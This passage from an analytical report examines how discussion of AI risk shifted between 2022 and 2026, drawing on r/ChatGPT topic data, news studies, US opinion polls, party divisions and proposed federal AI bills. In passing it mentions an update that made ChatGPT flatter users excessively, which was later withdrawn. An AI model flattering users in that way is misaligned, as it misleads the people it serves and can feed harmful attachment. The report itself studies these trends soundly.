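The researchers also concluded that the forum had not split into camps, because 94% of authors had written in both styles. This figure is hard to accept because the 454 authors in the original collection wrote 901 posts, fewer than two each, so nearly every author would have needed to write exactly one post in each style. The calculation probably counts many single posts toward both. It also doesn't compare the same authors before and after the launch, so it can't show whether anyone's writing changed.

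### Three years of posts by ChatGPT's users

A Reddit user opened the forum r/ChatGPT one day after ChatGPT's launch. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts written there by 89,346 people from December 2022 to November 2025. They used software to find recurring topics without specifying any in advance, removed those that were too general, too rare or irrelevant, and had an LLM mark which of the remaining 86 each post discussed.

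Dai and colleagues report the share of posts on each topic at the start and end of the period, and a figure for "change". To calculate the change, they fitted a straight line through all the daily shares and divided its value at the end by its value at the start, rather than dividing the later share by the earlier one. The line depends less on what was in the news in the first or last month. If a topic peaked in 2023 or 2025, the line starts or ends at the peak. The table gives both calculations for some of the topics closest to the debate about risk. An asterisk marks a change that is not statistically significant after correction for the number of topics tested.

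| Topic | January 2023 | November 2025 | Later share ÷ earlier share | Change on fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions about AI's future | 5.6% | 1.7% | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Ethical, legal or copyright concerns | 2.3% | 0.7% | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| How LLMs represent knowledge | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Societal impacts, risks and controversies | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.98 | 0.85* |
| Societal collapse and existential threats | 1.9% | 1.3% (April 2025) | 0.68 | 0.91* |
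| Privacy concerns | 0.8% | 2.6% | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Hallucinations (invented facts) | 0.2% | 1.4% | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Frustration with product updates | 2.4% | 7.8% | 3.3 | 2.5* |
| Emotional support or therapy | 0.7% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 5.1 |

The result in the row on existential threats depends on how the change is calculated. Comparing the two monthly shares gives a fall of about a third, but the fitted line falls by only 9%, which is too little to distinguish from no change. Users clearly made fewer predictions and raised fewer ethical and legal concerns, but the figures don't show that they lost interest in existential threats.

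The results support half of Maslej's claim that people moved from asking what AI can do to asking what it does to society. Speculation about future abilities fell by more than two thirds. General discussion of AI's impact on society didn't take its place, and stayed at about 4.5% of posts. (In the news sample, which ends much earlier, descriptions of AI as something that affects other things did become more common, rising from 0.6% to 1.0% of the roles that AI played in a sentence.)

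The posts that replaced the predictions were mostly about the product. In January 2023, 61% of requests for help were questions about how to use ChatGPT or requests for guidance, but by November 2025 only 26% were. Over the same period, complaints that it wasn't working as expected rose from 17% of requests for help to 32%. These complaints are more concrete than predictions because they identify a system and a fault that other people can look for. But many of them have little to do with risk. Someone whose chat history has vanished may have no view on whether AI is dangerous.

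People may also still care about a topic after they stop posting about it. Dai and colleagues point out that people post about what strikes them as new or upsetting. Users may have stopped writing about copyright because they had heard the arguments, or because they had moved to a more specialised forum. About half of each day's posts came from people who had never posted there before, and the average user posted 1.5 times in three years. Because the people posting were largely different over time, a change in the forum's topics is weak evidence that users learned anything.

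Another result is consistent with alarm fading in 2024. Dai and colleagues also simulated following the forum in real time, updating the list of topics whenever it no longer fitted the posts. The September 2023 list included a topic for controversy, danger and bans. In the next list, from April 2024, that topic was gone and there was a new one for low-quality AI-generated content.

### A problem that users revealed without debating it

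Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and about feeling attached to it began to increase in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. Dai and colleagues calculated that their monitoring method could have raised an alert about therapy by 29 October 2024. The first press report they found of psychosis apparently brought on by ChatGPT came out in May 2025. A month earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made the model flatter users excessively.

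This is some of the best evidence for OpenAI's argument that people discover a technology's effects by using it. Users themselves described confiding in chatbots in large numbers, so no expert had to predict it. Their attachment was also strong. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30% of the complaints about the new model involved emotional support or companionship, compared with about 2% of ChatGPT messages by OpenAI's own count.

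But most of these users weren't debating a risk. A forum can contain evidence of a new problem long before its members start to argue about it. Among posts about therapy but not companionship, one in five told a personal story of how ChatGPT had helped. General discussion of what chatbots do to people's minds remained a small part of the forum. Such posts rose from 1% to 24% of those that used the word "bot" or "chatbot", but few posts used those words by then, so that 24% is about 0.3% of all posts.

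### New speakers or new habits

Rauchfleisch and colleagues showed that the tone of the debate on Twitter changed in the first two months mainly because sceptics joined later. News and forum discussion could also become more concrete because new people join. If journalists who cover fraud start to write about AI, the average article will describe more actual crimes even if no technology reporter writes differently. The studies of news, LessWrong and r/ChatGPT all compare groups of texts, and none follows the same writers over time.

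Readers gain from a well-described case whether it comes from someone who used to argue less concretely or from someone new to the debate, so the difference may not matter much for the debate as a whole. It matters a great deal for the theory that using a chatbot improves a person's reasoning, because a newcomer may already have argued just as concretely about other subjects.

Rauchfleisch and colleagues also cite a study of Japanese tweets in which early posts discussed future possibilities and later ones discussed practical uses, as supporters of wide release would expect. In the team's own data, users from more individualistic countries joined the discussion earlier and were more critical of ChatGPT, while users from countries with a stronger dislike of uncertainty were less often positive. Results from English-language news or a mostly American forum may therefore not hold elsewhere.

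### How warnings lose their details

*Method, Mind, and Morality*, by Jacy Reese Anthis and two colleagues, examines what happens to ideas about AI as they spread. They analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts up to April 2023, and interviewed people who work in AI (30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023). Their software grouped words that people use in similar ways. On Twitter, the words closest to the topic of existential risk were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out", which describe possible outcomes but not how they would come about. In newspapers, the topic of the Hollywood strike included words such as "residuals" and "unions", which refer to particular demands and parties.

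The interviews suggest that details got lost because people found AI so complicated and fast-moving that they relied on simple ways of describing it. One interviewee told his family only that he worked in something like software engineering. Anthis and his colleagues think that warnings lose detail in the same way. Someone may argue that superintelligence is coming and that governments should therefore regulate the industry strictly, but people repeat the prediction and leave out the call for regulation. An investor who hears the short version may put money into AI. Their example is Altman's remark that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. They present this as a plausible mechanism and did not measure it.

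Anthis and his colleagues interviewed people with a median of five years' experience in AI, far more contact with the technology than chatbot users get. Those who discussed the ethics of AI usually stressed either its benefits or its risks, and seldom weighed one against the other. One said that when he hears a word like "catastrophic", "I switch off completely". The researchers found the interviewees through LinkedIn events and did not seek a representative sample, but the interviews are a reason to doubt that familiarity alone makes people argue well.

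### More about systems and harms than about causes

The strongest evidence that the debate became more concrete is that people named specific AI systems. After ChatGPT launched, between half and three quarters of the AI articles on most of the news sites mentioned it. People also named more kinds of harm. For example, journalists wrote about exam cheating, LessWrong users discussed the misuse of open models, and r/ChatGPT users discussed loss of privacy.

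Explanations of how the technology works did not become more common. They were rare in the discussion of health, and on r/ChatGPT the share of posts about how LLMs represent knowledge fell by more than half. Dai and colleagues see this as normal for a product that people have got used to, just as few people care how a refrigerator works. The loss matters more in a debate about risk, because a user who has seen ChatGPT invent a source can report the fault without understanding it, but needs some idea of the cause to judge whether a more capable model would do the same, or something worse. None of these studies counted proposed remedies. Politicians and company heads appeared more often in the news, which may mean that more articles discussed laws, but an article can quote a senator without describing a proposal.

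These researchers also didn't score the quality of arguments, such as whether a writer gave reasons for a claim or answered an objection. Their latest data, posts from r/ChatGPT, stop in November 2025, before the alarm of 2026. A better test would use the same outlets throughout, take equal numbers of articles from each year from 2021 to 2026, and follow some of the same journalists. Coders would score the arguments as well as the details, without knowing the dates. The researchers would first have to remove product names, because a mention of ChatGPT would reveal roughly when an article was written.

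## What surveys show about worry and priority

Only a small minority of people write news stories or forum posts, so learning what everyone else thinks requires polls. Small differences in how pollsters ask a question can change the answers a great deal. Nearly all the polls below are American.

### One jump, then a level line

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) contains the full series of results.

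| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally both | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Almost all of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the share of people who were mainly concerned rose by 14 points. The share who felt both equally fell by ten points, and the share who were mainly excited fell by five. Since 2023 concern has stayed between 50% and 52%, and differences that small may be due to chance.

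Overall concern stayed level, but two age groups moved in opposite directions. Concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, and McClain and Park focus on this rise. Concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%, which roughly offset it.

Pew's question also can't show whether people's worry has become more intense. A person who was slightly uneasy in 2023 and is terrified now gives the same answer both times. Pew did its 2026 interviews in June, before the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation, so the series doesn't cover the alarm that followed.

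Gallup and Bentley University instead ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% said more harm in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. In both this series and Pew's, the 2026 figure is almost the same as the 2023 one, though Pew's stayed flat in between. Both also show young adults becoming more negative about AI. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who see more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

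### Middle answers and opt-in panels

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, the economist Max Roser (2026), who founded the website Our World in Data, compared five recent surveys to see whether the wording of the questions changes the overall picture. He found that more Americans were negative about AI than positive in all five, though the wording changed the size of the gap. Three of the surveys show how much the results depend on whether people can choose a middle answer.

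| Survey in 2026 | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, March | 55% | Not offered | 34% |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's survey, but by only about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. Many people who lean towards AI probably choose the middle answer when they can. The questions also differ in that Pew asks about feelings and Quinnipiac asks about harm and good in people's daily lives. But a March NBC News poll, reported by The Washington Times (2026), had a similar result to Quinnipiac's: 57% of voters thought AI's costs outweigh its benefits, and 34% thought the opposite. So more Americans dislike AI than like it, but Pew's ratio makes opinion look more lopsided than it is.

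Pew has also changed its wording. Roser points out that in 2021 Pew gave a short definition before asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs". The answer options were the same, and Pew treats the results as one trend.

Roser used only probability samples. He warns about opt-in panels, citing one on which a fifth of US adults under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. Pew put the same question to its own randomly recruited panel, and 3% agreed. Some people on opt-in panels click through for the payment without reading, and even a few of them can make a rare opinion look much more common than it is.

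Opt-in polls are less misleading when an opinion is common. YouGov (2026), which uses an opt-in panel, found in May that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In September, a probability survey by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, found that 64% did. The figures are close enough to support the same conclusion, that most Americans held this view. Opt-in polls deserve more suspicion when a result depends on a small group, such as people who say extinction is almost certain.

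### Who fears extinction depends on the question

The share of people who fear that AI could end humanity ranges from a tenth to three-quarters, depending on the poll. The highest figure, 73%, comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September. In that poll, 38% of respondents said they were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

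This question measures unease about a possibility without putting a number on the risk, and the words "could potentially" make it easy to agree. Somebody who thinks there is one chance in a hundred may well be very concerned, just as people worry about a house fire without expecting one. Roser's summary, that 73% believe there is a risk, is fair. But *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) overstates a Politico poll on whether AI could destroy humanity, since people can think that it could without being terrified.

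YouGov (2025) asked about a more definite outcome, AI "causing the end of the human race", and found 43% concerned in June 2025, up from 37% in March. Of those concerned in June, 16% were very concerned. Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so if the March poll was as large as the June one, the rise was only just bigger than chance could produce. The wording, the kind of sample, and the fifteen months between the polls, which included Coxon's post, could all have contributed to the 30-point gap between YouGov and Quinnipiac, but nobody can tell from these two polls how much each did.

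A poll by *The Argument*, an American magazine, asked voters about the probability of extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of the 3,008 registered voters polled from 29 May to 3 June 2026 said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Figures are lowest when pollsters ask people to compare risks. In Western countries, only 9% to 16% of people list AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. Someone who is afraid of AI may still leave it off this list if she thinks nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change are more likely causes.

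A person can therefore give different answers without changing her opinion. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and she can name three more likely causes of extinction.

| Question | Result | Her likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% concerned | Concerned |
| Concerned about AI causing the end of the human race? | 43% concerned | Perhaps concerned |
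| Likely that humanity goes extinct because of AI? | 27% likely | Unlikely |
| Which three causes of extinction are likeliest? | 9–16% name AI | Leaves out AI |

Campaigners can cite a real poll to say that three-quarters of Americans fear extinction, and sceptics can cite another to say that hardly anyone does. Of the four questions, the one in *The Argument*'s poll is the most relevant to a debate about how probable the danger is, though "likely" is vague and the question as Jain reports it has no date. The 73% figure is better evidence of how many people would listen to a politician who raised the subject.

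### Misuse, jobs and control

Quinnipiac also asked people which of two dangers concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity (misuse), while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm (misalignment). Because people had to choose, the 33% leaves out anyone who worries about agents but worries more about misuse. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

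More people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than expect it to destroy humanity. In Pew's June survey, 71% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs. In Gallup's survey, 79% expected fewer jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

People are much less worried about their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year before but still about a third of the share who expect the country to lose jobs. In YouGov's polls, the share of workers concerned that AI might eliminate their job or reduce their hours stayed at 34% or 35% between July 2023 and June 2025. Most people seem to expect the losses to affect somebody else, which may help explain why such a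 common worry has had so little political effect.

Many people also distrust AI companies' motives. In May, CBS News (2026) asked what the companies were trying to encourage people to use AI for. Replacing human workers and giving the companies more power were each chosen by 78%, but 71% also said scientific and medical advances, and 68% said making tasks easier. Most Americans evidently believe both good and bad things about the industry, so people in the large negative majorities may still see benefits.

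Large majorities want people to stay in charge. AP-NORC found that eight in ten adults want the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that fewer than one in ten would let AI decide on its own who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% would not allow AI any part in it. The public is far more cautious than Amodei was when he said that people would want to hand life-critical cases over to AI.

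### Slowing down or stopping

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but more want to slow it down than to stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what US companies should do, 47% chose slowing down, while 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News also found that people preferred a slowdown to a halt. AP-NORC asked only about speed, and 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). People who answered "too fast" could want either a slowdown or a halt.

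The 30% who chose stopping supported a halt only until evaluators could reliably test AI for safety, not a permanent ban. How long that would take is a technical question that most respondents can't be expected to have considered. If a reliable test is a year away, the halt would be something like the pause proposed in the open letter of March 2023, but if nobody knows how to build one, its length is unknown.

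People also agree more easily on a goal than on how to reach it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development. But in a May poll by Fox News (2026), registered voters split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on regulation or act alone. This is one of the most important choices, because a slowdown that applies only to American companies would leave Chinese ones free to catch up. In AP-NORC's poll, slightly fewer than half thought it highly important for the government to focus on competing with China.

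### Whether concern rose in 2026

In September 2026 two pollsters seemed to contradict each other about whether concern over AI was rising. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) presented a poll from 18 to 21 September. Nine days later Quinnipiac reported that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from 55% in March.

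Both polls could be right, because they asked about different things. YouGov's respondents rated how serious AI's risks are. A person who had just read Coxon's post might rate them higher without changing her view of how AI affects her daily life. Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure for its question about human survival, so its poll can't show whether that fear had grown. The samples also differed, and members of YouGov's online panel may have been more likely than other people to see the post.

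Quinnipiac had recorded a larger change before the alarm. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the March figure of 55% was 11 points higher than in April 2025. In YouGov's polls, the share who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Gallup's figure for "more harm than good" rose eight points between 2025 and 2026. Pew's figures, by contrast, barely changed in those years.

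One explanation is that these pollsters ask what AI will do, while Pew asks how people feel. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 may have begun to expect actual harm only later. If so, Pew's flat trend is good evidence that few new people became worried, but weak evidence that existing worry stayed the same. Opinion of AI probably got worse after 2024, but not only because of the September 2026 warnings.

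### Wide but shallow

According to the third view of the debate, many people tell pollsters they worry about AI, but their worry goes no further than that. In 2024, Bengio similarly feared that the world might sleepwalk into a catastrophe that many people had known was possible, because they had not given enough priority to preventing it.

*The Argument*'s poll is the most striking evidence for this view. Only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues, although 27% thought it likely to cause human extinction. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and included AI. So about one in 14 of those who expected extinction ranked AI as a top issue, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. The figures are rounded, so the true rates could be a little higher or lower, but expecting extinction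 seems to have had almost no effect on how voters ranked AI.

The title of Jain's article says that these voters "don't care", which goes too far, because people can care about many things that are not among their top two. But even fewer people choose AI when pollsters let them name any problem. Every month Gallup asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list, and sorts the answers into categories. From January to July, the category for advances in computers and technology stayed below 0.5%, or fewer than six people in a sample of 1,200, except in April, when it reached 1% (Gallup, 2026). In July, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration, and 11% the cost of living.

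This is partly because the question is so demanding. Healthcare got 4% in July and guns got less than 0.5%, yet both issues have decided American elections. Also, a worker who fears that AI will take her job may answer "jobs", which Gallup counts under unemployment. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in closely contested districts to pick one top priority for Congress from a list, and 1% picked AI. Housing also got 1%, but few people would conclude that Americans don't care about housing costs. These results show that AI is not voters' top concern, but they are poor evidence that voters don't care about it.

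### AI in the midterm elections

All of those rankings predate the alarm of September, which had not made AI a leading issue by the midterm elections of 3 November. In October, Gallup found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026), and Pew's results were similar (Hartig, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Associated Press, 2026) reported voters' priorities for after the election. AP-NORC's respondents put the cost of living well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026).

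But AI did affect the elections through data centers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. Large majorities opposed having a data center in their own community. Opposition had grown quickly. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a September 2025 poll in which the public was evenly split. According to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, polls by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49% opposed early in 2026 and 61% that summer.

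The exit poll probably overstates how much data centers mattered to voters, because voters asked directly whether something mattered tend to say yes. The Ipsos pollster Alec Tyson made the same point about AI before the election, in an article that techyes' *Ai midterm elections data centers jobs* (2026) reproduces. He said that when pollsters ask people what is on their minds, AI and data centers don't top the list, "at least not yet". He thought that voters can focus on only a few leading issues and that there were already plenty in 2026.

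Opposing a data center is also different from worrying about AI risk. In a poll reported by RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% named higher electricity costs as their greatest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. A resident who fights a data center because of her electricity bill may have no opinion about superintelligence. The elections therefore showed that AI can influence votes when it affects a particular place, but they provided little evidence about whether fear of extinction can.

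### Whether the low priority is unreasonable

One test of a reasonable debate is whether people give AI a priority that fits their beliefs. Most of the 73% in Quinnipiac's poll pass, because someone can be somewhat concerned about a possible future danger and still consistently vote on the price of food.

A quarter of voters think AI will probably cause extinction but still leave it out of their top two issues. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended the right in 2022. *The Argument*'s respondents also opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain's colleague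 Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that AI will become a priority only after a crisis. Jain's account explains why these voters rank AI low, but it doesn't justify the ranking, because by the time they see extinction affecting their own lives, it will be too late to prevent it.

A second explanation is distrust, which would make the low ranking more sensible. Voters can't use an election to reduce a danger if they think no candidate will deal with it. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party. Thirty-one percent approved of President Trump's handling of AI. Quinnipiac found that 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a January Fox News poll, only 36% were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly.

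Distrust can't be the whole explanation, though. In Gallup's July survey, more people named the government as the country's biggest problem than named anything else. Americans who distrust politicians evidently still care about the things politicians handle badly. They also still rank the cost of living highly, although they have little reason to think either party will lower it.

Lack of a way to act is a better explanation than distrust alone. People who object to a data center can go to a county meeting, where officials can refuse a permit, but people who fear superintelligence have no such meeting, and until autumn 2026 few candidates offered a policy they could vote for. As this explanation predicts, people became politically active on the part of AI they could do something about. But Jain's explanation predicts the same thing, because data centers are also the part of AI that people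 can see and hear, so the contrast doesn't settle which explanation is right.

Another possible explanation is that many of the 27% don't firmly believe what they told the pollster. It is easy to answer "likely" to a question one has never considered. Jerusalem Demsas, the editor of *The Argument*, said in the discussion of the poll that public opinion on AI was still forming "in real time". The tiny difference between the two groups' rankings fits this explanation. If a quarter of the country were convinced that AI would end humanity, at least a few more of them would probably put it near the top of their list, however little they trusted politicians.

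Pollsters could test these explanations by asking everyone who calls extinction likely two more questions: when they expect it, and whether they think any candidate or law could make it less likely. People who answer "in a few centuries" or "nothing would help" have a consistent reason to vote on other issues, but people who expect extinction within 20 years and think a law could prevent it do not.

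## Party divisions and proposed laws

Laws against the dangers of AI are harder to pass once the parties have taken opposite sides, and American voters have begun to divide over AI along party lines. In early polls, in 2023, Republicans were more worried than Democrats, but by the autumn of 2026 Democrats were more worried.

### How the parties changed places

Pew's question about whether AI makes people more concerned or more excited shows the first half of this change. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* puts concern about 15 points higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2021 and 2023, though Pew's own figures imply a gap of 13 points for 2023. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that the gap had closed by June 2025 because Democrats had become more concerned and Republicans less.

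The table compares that result with three others. The extinction figures come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* and compare conservatives with liberals instead of the two parties. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the confidence figures, which come from a February 2026 survey that Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) describe in *Americans and AI 2026*.

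| Answer | Period | Republicans or conservatives | Democrats or liberals |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2023 to 2025 | 59% → 50% | 46% → 51% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 2023 to 2026 | 45% → 44% | 42% → 61% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | 2024 to 2026 | 70% → 61% | 54% → 74% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly | 2024 to 2026 | 60% → 53% | 59% → 65% |

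AI is still a partisan issue, although it doesn't look like one from the first row alone. On extinction and on the companies, two groups that used to agree have moved well apart, and on government regulation the parties have swapped positions. The 19-point rise in fear of extinction among liberals also counts against the complaint that the left dismisses AI, although Kagan-Kans was complaining about writers, not voters.

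Polls from the autumn of 2026 show that Democrats were clearly more worried about AI than Republicans. In September, YouGov found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

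That gap of about 25 points may be recent. In a YouGov poll in early May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast. In YouGov's (2026) next poll, three weeks later, the figures were 71% and 66%. The parties probably moved apart over the summer, but YouGov uses an opt-in panel and AP-NORC a random sample, so some of the difference between the polls could come from their methods.

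### Party loyalty or a change of government

One explanation is party sorting, in which voters adopt the opinion they associate with their party, often after learning it from the party's leaders. President Trump has argued against slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage, and some of the loudest warnings in September came from politicians on the left. Voters who follow such cues would hold the views their party's voters reported in the September polls without having learned anything about AI.

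The other explanation is that voters are reacting to who governs. Pew asked about confidence in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and again in 2026, when Trump was. Trump's administration favoured deregulation and reversed earlier federal oversight. On this account, Democrats lost confidence because they disliked the new policy or the people running it, and Republicans gained some because they approved.

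The answers about confidence fit this second explanation well. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54% of Democrats in Anderson and Bishop's survey trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 36% trusted the United States. About a third of Republicans trusted the EU, and 54% trusted the United States. Democrats evidently hadn't given up on regulation but doubted that this government would do it well.

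Opinions of particular companies show the same pattern. The Washington Times (2026) reported on the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, in which OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's gap in 2026 was only one point. Earlier that year, the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let its technology be used for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Voters may judge an AI company partly by its relationship with the president. But Anthropic was new to the poll in 2026, so there is no earlier score to show whether its gap had changed.

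Republicans also haven't simply adopted the president's view. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, found that 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance overall, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% weren't sure. It also found that 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, compared with 80% of Democrats. If party sorting were far advanced, more Republicans would probably approve of the policy and fewer would put safety first.

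A change of government is a harder way to explain fear of extinction, but the danger from AI depends partly on safeguards. A liberal who thought in 2023 that the government would restrain AI companies, and thinks in 2026 that it won't, has a sound reason to worry more about the same technology. Some liberals have surely just adopted their side's opinion, and the polls can't show how many.

On balance, the change of government explains more of the evidence than party sorting does. If so, Democrats' confidence should recover under the next Democratic president, and liberals' fear of extinction should fall a little, even if AI has become more capable by then.

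### What both parties want

Most members of both parties told AP-NORC it was highly important that the government keep AI under human control and protect workers. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* reports that 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes an Annenberg survey of 1,330 citizens in which two-thirds thought the government had done too little to rein in AI, with almost no difference between the parties.

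These questions are easy to agree on because they leave out trade-offs. When AP-NORC asked about other priorities, Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats the environment. A law to slow AI down would require choosing between some of these goals, and Republicans and Democrats might then no longer agree.

Politicians don't divide neatly by party either. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted down a moratorium on state AI laws. Tech Brew describes a split within the Republican Party between its populists and its allies in Silicon Valley. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found that Republican voters were also divided, in their case over whether government policy would ensure that AI is used properly, while most Democrats and independents doubted it would.

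In the week after Coxon's resignation became news, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The same week, members of both parties urged House leaders to act immediately, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

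Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers of Congress, some meant to regulate the industry and others to help it grow. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. Members of both parties sponsor these bills, so party division alone is a poor explanation for why they stalled.

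### The proposals of late 2026

By early December three bills in Congress dealt broadly with the most advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of tests for advanced models, and all would let the government block dangerous ones. Their other requirements differ. The table also includes a narrower bill and the White House's voluntary agreement with the companies.

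| Measure | Main provisions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Rep. Lori Trahan | Regulator, tests and power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Bill, not law |
| MONITOR Act, from Sen. Adam Schiff | Regulator and tests, with government approval required before an advanced model is released | Bill, not law |
| SAFE AI Act, from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Regulator and tests, with government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
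| AI Kill Switch Act, from Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Developers must be able to slow or shut down their models, and the government may order it | Bill, not law |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Safety teams and outside auditors at six companies | Signed, voluntary |

The SAFE AI Act is the most far-reaching proposal, but it is also the furthest from becoming law. It is a discussion draft, which its writers circulate for comment before formally introducing it. Most of its measures would not start until 18 months after Congress passed it. Maloy is its only Republican backer.

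The bills also changed quickly on whether federal law should override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a draft in June 2026 that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan as a cosponsor, was still meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a "patchwork" of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, neither Trahan's revised version nor the other two bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

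### The kill switch bill

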